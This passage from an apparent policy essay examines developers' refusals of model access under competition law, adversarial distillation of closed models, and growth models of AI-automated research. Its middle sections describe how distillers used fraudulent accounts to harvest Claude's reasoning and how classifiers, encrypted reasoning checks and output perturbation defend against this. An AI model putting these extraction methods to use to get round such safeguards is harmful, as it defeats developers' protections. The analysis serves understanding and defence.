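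Windsurf could have argued for a narrower market, such as models good enough to run a coding agent, where Claude's share might have been larger. But it would have had to show that programmers could not readily switch to another model, which would have been very hard by early 2026. Brookings notes that the newest OpenAI and Google models had improved at coding as sharply as Claude, and that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 offered similar coding ability at a much lower price. Cursor would have had an even weaker claim against OpenAI, since 95% of its traffic already went to other models.

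A customer would have more trouble if every leading developer refused it at once, as Brookings fears they might. Each developer could still cite its own modest market share, and section 2 does not forbid companies from independently making similar decisions. An agreement to refuse would raise different legal questions, which a later section covers.

A refusal that is lawful while there are three comparable models could also become unlawful if one developer pulled so far ahead that only its model was good enough for the job. Dinneen and Vagle think people should take seriously the possibility that self-improving AI systems will leave open-weight models and companies' in-house models far behind. The law would then give developers the least freedom to keep their models from rivals when they had the most reason to do so.

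### European rules on dominant companies

European Union law forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and a company can be dominant at a lower market share than American law requires for a monopoly. The EU's highest court presumes dominance at 50%, while the European Commission, which enforces the rules, says in its guidance that dominance is unlikely below 40%. Menlo's figures put Anthropic at the edge of that range, although a European case would need European figures.

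Even a dominant company may usually refuse to supply a competitor. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The court said a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, had no objective justification, and concerned something that company could not do without. The publisher lost because it could still deliver by post and sell through shops and kiosks. A coding start-up with three or four comparable models to choose from would seem to lose for the same reason.

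A newer decision, from 2025, could help the start-up. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders to use, a refusal can be an abuse even if the outsider could survive without the platform. A model sold through an API was arguably built for outsiders too, so the start-up might win without proving that the model was indispensable. It would still have to prove that the developer was dominant, and close substitutes make that difficult too.

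The EU regulates large digital platforms under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, but Dinneen and Vagle note that the Commission left AI services off the list of services the Act covers. Windsurf lost its access within days, while they note that ordinary European competition cases can take years.

### Should developers have to treat rivals equally?

Because existing law gives customers so little protection, several writers have proposed a new rule. Brookings supports a ban on "unreasonable discrimination" between customers in similar positions, an idea from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) write that under such a rule, a developer could not cut off a customer for competing with it in another market, give its own applications better prices, speed or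 quality, or use customers' data to copy their products. Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt group, and Wheeler once chaired the US communications regulator.

Brookings compares AI models to railways and telephone networks, which governments have long required to serve everyone on fair terms. A start-up may spend years building a product on someone else's model, and the supplier can then launch a competing product and cut the start-up off. Investors who expect this will be reluctant to fund the start-up. Brookings admits that cutting off a customer may achieve little while the customer can switch to other models, but it does not think customers should have to rely on that. It also sees little chance of Congress passing a fair-access rule for AI models soon.

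The best argument against requiring developers to serve rivals is that a supplier should not have to help build its own replacement. A model can help a rival build a better model, by writing its training code or supplying answers to train on, whereas a railway that carries a competitor's goods does not help it build a better railway. Suppose a rival pays the leader $10 million to use its model and so finishes its own three months earlier. If this costs the leader $200 million in sales, the fee covers only 5% of the loss, and a ban on price discrimination would prevent the leader from charging the rival more to make up the difference. Developers might then keep their best models for internal use or invest less in them, a risk of forced sharing that the Supreme Court warned about in *Trinko*.

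This reply is convincing against a duty to supply OpenAI or xAI with a model for their own research. It is much less convincing for an independent company that makes legal or coding software, because that company can take the developer's customers without building a new model. Lawmakers could therefore let developers forbid the training of competing models but not the building of competing applications. OpenAI's and Google's clauses already draw roughly this line. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 might also survive such a rule, since they depend on what customers ask for, not on who they are.

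Windsurf and Cursor are harder to classify. Ramzanali and Wheeler treat the Windsurf cutoff as a clear abuse, but Anthropic could say that a coding tool about to join OpenAI was no longer in a similar position to an independent one. Cursor offers its own models, and its owner also develops Grok. A regulator could require the supplier to try restricting the use of its models' outputs before cutting off such a customer. OpenAI and SpaceX say they have agreed on protections of this kind but have not published them, so a regulator could not yet use them as a template for others.

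## Can rivals learn from a closed model's outputs, and can the developer stop them?

Rivals can learn a good deal from a closed model's outputs, and the developer can make this harder but probably cannot prevent it. A contract can forbid customers to train a competing model on its answers, but customers need to see those answers and can save them as training data. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse several Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Their accusations are detailed, but most of the evidence comes from the two companies themselves, and nobody has published a measurement of how much the accused developers gained.

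### Two ways to train on another model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. In distillation, a student model learns either from all of a teacher model's probabilities or only from the text the teacher wrote.

If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to make this loss as small as possible:

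L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The cat slept on the". The teacher assigns "sofa" 0.7, "bed" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1, while the student assigns them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The loss is −(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.3), or about 1.00. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be at its minimum, about 0.80. Training therefore raises the student's probability for "sofa" and lowers it for the other two words, more for "roof" than for "bed".

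An API usually returns only text. If the teacher writes "sofa", the loss for that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and training pushes "bed" and "roof" down equally, even though the teacher gives "bed" twice the probability of "roof". Over 1,000 replies to the same prompt, the teacher would write "sofa" about 700 times, "bed" 200 times and "roof" 100 times, and the average loss would be about 1.00 again. Training on sampled text therefore has the same effect on average, but the rival needs far more examples.

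Developers often distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this authorised distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It uses the same term for training on an open model under a permissive licence. It calls distillation adversarial when someone copies a model's abilities without permission, usually with access only to the model's outputs.

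### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher model works out how far a man drives in nine years if he covers 37,000 miles every four months. Its reasoning is that a year contains three four-month periods, so the man drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 miles in nine years. A student model that sees this reasoning can learn each step and reuse it with other numbers, while one that sees only the answer has to find a method that produces it and may just memorise the number.

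A model's reasoning can also contain information that its final answer leaves out, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explained in November 2026. Anthropic considers this reasoning the most valuable data a distiller can collect, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Both companies therefore hide the full reasoning from customers. But Allouah and colleagues found that student models trained on summaries of commercial models' reasoning still gained some ability.

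OpenAI tested how much a model's hidden reasoning adds when another model is trained on its outputs. It trained two copies of the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what a customer sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. At first, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave both students reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact reasoning then stayed ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better at smaller budgets. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning can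 limit the spread of cyberattack skills, but a rival that can do further training may lose rather little by seeing only the visible output.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

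| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that reason and use tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

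MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of these exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. DeepSeek may have gained more than its small share suggests, because it used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers. In reinforcement learning, a student model can improve from grades on its own answers, without copying any text. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, it saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

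Anthropic has since accused others. In June it attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a trade-press report, puts one Alibaba operation that Anthropic disclosed in September at 151 million exchanges.

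OpenAI had made a similar charge against DeepSeek in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model R1 (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). It repeated the charge in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI attributed some such attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. Google has documented similar activity without naming anyone, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

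The Chinese government rejects the claims and has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek answered the earlier charge about R1 when Nature published its paper on the model in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its base model had learned from web pages that included AI-written text. That reply does not address Anthropic's later accusation. In October 2026 Anthropic also accused Z.ai of distilling Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

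Outsiders have confirmed little of this. SCSP describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic says it identified the three developers named in its February report with high confidence, using network and account data and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot, but it competes with those companies too.

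American intelligence, cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies sided with the American companies in September 2026. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies have no models to sell, and they may have seen evidence that the American companies lack. But their account of DeepSeek lists twelve American models and nine kinds of skill without showing how the agencies know. It also includes GPT-5 among the models used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, yet OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions.

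### How developers defend their models

A single request from a distiller can look like any other, so Anthropic and OpenAI search for patterns across many accounts and ban those involved. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

Each company sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own service. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. OpenAI has since confirmed that it shares technical signs of such campaigns with other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Although the three companies compete hard, this help is easy for them to give because it does little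 to improve a rival's models and protects all of them against the same competitors. The American agencies' September advisory also recommended such sharing and called for cloud providers and resellers to take part.

Other defences protect the hidden reasoning. When a customer's software holds a long conversation with Claude, the API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the conversation around the reasoning has not changed. On several models, it also checks that the reasoning belongs to the same account or a linked one. Anthropic applied the conversation check first to new accounts, then to all accounts on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

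The restrictions also cause problems for honest developers. Many of them shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, which can now cause an error. They can instead use Anthropic's summarising tool or let the API discard the old reasoning, but then the model may need many more tokens to finish the task.

Anthropic also runs a classifier that blocks requests meant to extract reasoning, and says the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic bans persistent offenders and limits their use. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that these include legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it has lost trillions of tokens of paid traffic because of these measures.

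In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data. The estimate rests on Anthropic's own evaluations, and Clubic reports that the company does not know how long the defences will hold. The estimate also covers only how much reasoning distillers obtain, not how much weaker their models become. A campaign that would otherwise have collected ten million pieces of reasoning would still collect between 100,000 and one million. That could still be useful, since DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes making capable small models from about 800,000 examples.

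OpenAI reported a similar improvement in tests where automated attackers adapted to its defences. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are also internal results, and human attackers may find methods the automated ones missed.

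Even if a developer hides its model's reasoning, rivals can still train on the answers. The developer could alter the model's text so that a student learns less from it, and Allouah and colleagues propose a way to do this that takes fairly little computation. They combine the teacher's probabilities for the next word with those of a small model that stands in for the rival's student. The combined model favours words that are plausible under the teacher and that the student would already predict. In the example of the sleeping cat, a version that weighted both models equally would multiply their probabilities for each word, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to one. The teacher would then choose "sofa", "bed" and "roof" with probabilities of about 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18, instead of its usual 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

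The drawback of this protection is that every user receives the altered text. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method had an overhead of about 1.6 times the teacher's running time, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest earlier defence. Allouah and colleagues also found that students could recover much of what such defences were meant to withhold. Students that gave more weight to the most useful examples scored roughly 50% higher than students that treated all examples alike. Earlier tests had used only the second kind of student, which made the defences look stronger than they were.

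The American agencies suggest that developers subtly alter answers, but only for suspected distillers. This would spare most customers, but anyone the developer wrongly suspected would face the same problem as with Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5.

### How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation?

Anthropic claimed in February that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The agencies went further and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The published research supports a more modest view.

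If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report averaged 5,000 tokens each, all three companies' exchanges would total 80 billion tokens. That is about 0.5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek says it pretrained V3. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could matter much more in post-training, where a small amount of well-chosen data can teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the companies wanted those skills.

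DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes another way to get such skills. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and no worked examples from a teacher. If the account is accurate, DeepSeek did not need another company's reasoning to make its best-known advance. But the paper also shows how useful distillation can be. A model with 32 billion weights did much better when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs than when it was trained by reinforcement learning alone.

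*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite with smaller models. Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights improved more through reinforcement learning than through distillation, even when the teacher tried each question eight times and the students saw only its correct solutions. DeepSeek's student learned from a far larger and stronger model, which may explain the difference. DeepSeek's experiment is closer to the position of a company copying Claude, but neither experiment shows how much a developer with a strong model of its own would gain from distillation.

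Such a developer also has to know how to use the data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of their effect, because researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse. He suspects Chinese developers have become good at solving this problem, in which case some of their gains from distillation would come from their own research. SCSP, which is worried about distillation, acknowledges real Chinese engineering progress and says benchmark scores cannot separate its effects from those of distillation. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, also calls the size of the transfer unclear.

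Distillation has probably saved the followers time in post-training, especially on coding agents, but the public evidence does not show that it explains most of their progress. To find out, someone would have to train the same large model with and without data from American models. The accused companies are best placed to do this but have little reason to publish the result.

Rivals can also benefit from a closed model without training on its outputs, as xAI's engineers did when they wrote code with Claude. According to the American agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code to develop its own software. Protecting Claude's reasoning would not prevent such use.

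### The charge of double standards

Critics find it hard to sympathise with closed developers who complain that others trained on their work without permission, because, as Computer Weekly notes, many people accuse the same companies of doing just that. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

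The usual reply is that permission makes the difference. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to use, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under a permissive licence as authorised. Anthropic says the Chinese companies used false accounts to reach a service that was closed to them. This answers the comparison with Thinking Machines well, but it is a poor answer to the authors, who had not given permission either.

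A closed developer could tell the authors that a model trained on novels does not replace the novels, whereas a rival distils Claude to replace it. The judge in the authors' case accepted part of this reasoning, holding that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Still, many writers and illustrators compete with AI models for work, so the two situations differ less than a developer might claim.

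The safety argument against distillation is separate from the closed developers' own record. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model can keep strong coding skills but learn little of the teacher's safety training, so it could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic cites GLM-5.3, which it says Z.ai built with cyber skills taken from leading American models. According to The Tribune, an American government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. But if Z.ai could have developed those skills almost as quickly by itself, better defences around Claude would have delayed the danger only slightly.

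## How could a lead grow once AI systems do AI research?

A leader's advantage could grow because it can use its best model to build the next one before anyone else has a model as good. The argument runs as follows:

1. Better models speed up AI research.
2. Faster research produces better models sooner.
3. The leader has the best model first.
4. The leader's lead therefore grows.

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large differences in capability and power. This is a conjecture, because the paper's model of AI progress does not include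 competing developers.

The three premises alone don't establish the conclusion, because ideas may become harder to find more quickly than AI systems get better at finding them, and followers also have models that speed up their research.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation that can also describe AI research:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · L^λ

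A is the level of a developer's software, meaning how much useful AI work the developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Better training methods, network designs and data raise A, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only about 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, A rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

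Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = kA, where k is a constant that depends on computing power. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. The ratio λ/β is usually called r. The growth rate therefore rises if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is 1.

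In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. After the next doubling it can run four. If the number of papers needed triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If it rises only by half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed. Taken literally, the second case leads to infinite progress after eight months. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point.

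The workforce of AI researchers could be very large from the start. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, according to an estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens would supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, and assume that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's.

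The equation makes the step from better software to more labour look more certain than it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which let a developer get more AI research from each chip, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. A million mediocre AI researchers might never make a discovery that one brilliant researcher would make, so it is unclear how many extra researchers a capability gain is equivalent to.

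### Would growth speed up?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson report a median estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

Eth and Davidson first raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out many gains in capability and post-training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware once AI systems could do all AI research.

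Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of them, the 90% interval includes values below 1. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

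That result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work would normally keep λ below 1. If λ were 0.70 and β 0.505, r would be the same, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17. The leader would still pull ahead in capability, but its rivals and governments would have much more time to respond.

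The estimates are also less independent than they look. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's report both draw heavily on the same earlier study. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. For example, the estimates measure research labour by counting authors of published papers, which can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also advances AI.

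These estimates of r concern what might happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They calculate that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise the productivity of AI research by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, after Claude models had gained 16 points on the index. That works out at about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably too high, so the true figure may be lower. But they also think the effect of each point is rising, and do not rule out reaching the 15% threshold soon.

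### The same lead in time, a wider gap in capability

A developer that is four months behind a rival with the same computing power and research ability will stay four months behind if each one's progress depends only on the level of its own software. When the follower reaches a given level, its AI researchers are as good as the leader's were at that level, so it improves from there as fast as the leader did. This holds however fast both developers progress.

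The ratio of their capabilities does change, as in the calculation from Mozilla's figures. If capability doubles every D months, a four-month lead makes the leader 2^(4/D) times as capable:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

Capability here means the software level A, not test scores. In Chan and colleagues' figures, the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. A four-month lead would at first make the leader less than twice as capable as the follower. By the time the leader was progressing ten times as fast, it would be more than 20 times as capable, even though the follower would still be only four months behind.

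So if growth accelerates, the ratio of the leader's capabilities to the follower's grows, as the argument concludes, but the lead in time grows only if the leader also has some other advantage, such as more computing power. If the follower has half as many chips, it can run half as many AI researchers at each software level. With λ at 0.7, it would then progress at 2^(−0.7), or about 62%, of the leader's speed, and would need about 19.5 months to make improvements that took the leader 12. A four-month lead would grow to about 11.5 months.

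A better model can help its developer get those chips by earning more revenue and attracting more investment. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in one version of their model. Adding chips this way is slower than improving software, because manufacturing them and building data centres takes time. It also depends on profitable customers, so a leader that kept its best model to itself would give up some of the money it needs to stay ahead.

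### What access is worth to a follower

Access to the leader's model can also change the lead measured in time, because the follower no longer has to rely on its own model for research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's unreleased internal model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, the leader's public model makes it 1.4 times as fast, and the follower's own model makes it 1.2 times as fast.

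A baseline month is the amount of research people without AI do in a month. In 12 months, the leader does 12 × 1.5 = 18 baseline months of research, a follower with access to the public model does 16.8, and a follower without access does 14.4. The follower therefore falls a further 1.2 baseline months behind the leader with access and 3.6 without it.

Now suppose a third developer sells a comparable model that makes research 1.35 times as fast. If the follower uses that model instead, it loses 1.8 baseline months.

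| Best model the follower can use | Baseline months of research in a year | Baseline months lost to the leader | Calendar months needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's public model | 16.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Third developer's model | 16.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Follower's own model | 14.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

If the two developers began the year level, the last column is the lead, in time, that the leader gains over the year. A follower with no alternative loses 2.4 baseline months of research a year when the leader refuses it access. If the third developer sells its model to the follower, the loss is only 0.6 baseline months, and there would be no loss if that model were as good as the leader's public one. The leader alone can therefore do little to hold back a rival as long as another developer close to the frontier will sell the rival its model. A partial restriction like the one on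 Fable 5 would also leave the follower with more to use than its own model.

These speed-ups apply to research as a whole, and a model can speed up coding much more than the rest of the work. If programming takes four months of a ten-month project and a model makes it four times as fast, the project still takes seven months, a speed-up of 1.43, even though programmers would report a fourfold gain.

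The example also leaves out the advantage a follower gets from having easier ideas left to find. In the growth model, the growth rates of two developers with the same amount of AI labour differ only through A^(−β). With β at 1, a follower at half the leader's software level would grow twice as fast. Unlimited access to the leader's best model could therefore let a follower catch up, not just keep pace. Real access is more limited, because the leader keeps its newest model to itself for a time, charges for the public one and can cap how much of it a rival uses.

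### Can AI researchers do without more computing power?

The main dispute over the growth model is whether AI systems doing research could keep making progress on a fixed number of chips. They could come up with thousands of ideas for training a better model, but the experiments needed to test those ideas also require chips, so adding more AI researchers would be of little use if they had to wait for computing power.

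Economists describe how far one input can replace another with an equation. If L is research labour, E is computing power for experiments and the two have equal weight, research output R is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is 1, labour can fully replace computing power. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. Suppose L and E both start at 1, so that R is also 1, and then labour grows without limit while computing power stays fixed. R cannot exceed 2 if ρ is −1, or 32 if ρ is −0.2.

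For the second case, Tom Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI systems could make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would still be fast enough to make a year's progress in about 12 days. But once extra labour could no longer raise R, progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. How far a leader could get before that slowdown depends on ρ, and Epoch AI, which Davidson quotes, knew of no good estimate of its value.

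Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour was a good substitute, so AI researchers could keep accelerating progress without many more chips. The second accounted for experiments near the frontier growing larger as the best models do, and found that labour could hardly replace computing power at all, so progress could speed up only if computing power grew too. Whitfill and Wu stress that their data on research computing power and wages are limited.

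The main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips, because each one needs less computing power. Eth and Davidson imagine that every researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. But if the best model is vastly larger by then, such experiments might reveal very little about it. Better software would also reduce the computing power needed for today's near-frontier experiments, but it would advance the frontier too, so the developer may not be able to run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

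There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson add that AI systems doing research could find mistakes before an experiment began, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare it with everything learned earlier. These systems could also work on prompts and the tools around a model, which doesn't require large training runs.

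Davidson was persuaded by a comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* about the history of the field. The ratio of labour to computing power has changed by several orders of magnitude. If each had strictly limited the other, a shortage of one should have stopped progress long ago, but progress has continued. Davidson concluded that ρ should be above −0.2 in the simple equation. He thought the argument was weaker if computing power meant the number of experiments near the frontier, because that number has not grown nearly as much as total computing power.

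Even a good idea may not help without more chips. The transformer, for example, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme form of this with the equation C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

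If computing power is the main limit on AI research, access to chips matters more than access to the leader's model. A leader with more chips could still pull ahead, but withholding its model from rivals would add less to its lead. A developer with a weaker model and plenty of chips would have a good chance of catching up.

### Harder ideas, human tasks and slow training

The growth model already assumes that ideas gradually get harder to find, but the difficulty may start to rise faster. A developer may soon run out of easy improvements in some parts of its software. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, even a perfect version could only double its performance. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents are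 still picking only the low-hanging fruit.

Fast progress on one part of the work can also have little effect on the whole. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they make that process free, the total cost falls only by half. After this burst of progress, further gains depend on the process that AI systems cannot improve.

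If growth slows for such reasons, a fixed lead in time becomes less valuable. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7, the first doubling takes 30 days, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After its first 100 days of automated research, a leader with a 100-day lead would be nearly six times as capable as its rival. By day 300 it would be only twice as capable, while still 100 days ahead.

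Eth and Davidson reply that there is no good reason to expect the limits of software to lie just above human ability. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood. By 2025 the largest training runs used nearly 100 times as many. If AI systems could learn as efficiently as people, then software still has a lot of room to improve. The limit may therefore be far away, but this doesn't show how fast a developer could move towards it.

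Some research tasks may remain difficult to automate. In *State of play of AI progress*, Interconnects argues that AI will become much better at writing code and finding bugs but that software projects will still face largely the same constraints. Eth and Davidson reply that researchers could concentrate on whatever tasks were left. If AI systems did 95% of the work, people could give the remaining 5% twenty times as much attention as before. The extra attention would help much less if the remaining tasks required rare judgment, or if twenty people could not do them faster than one.

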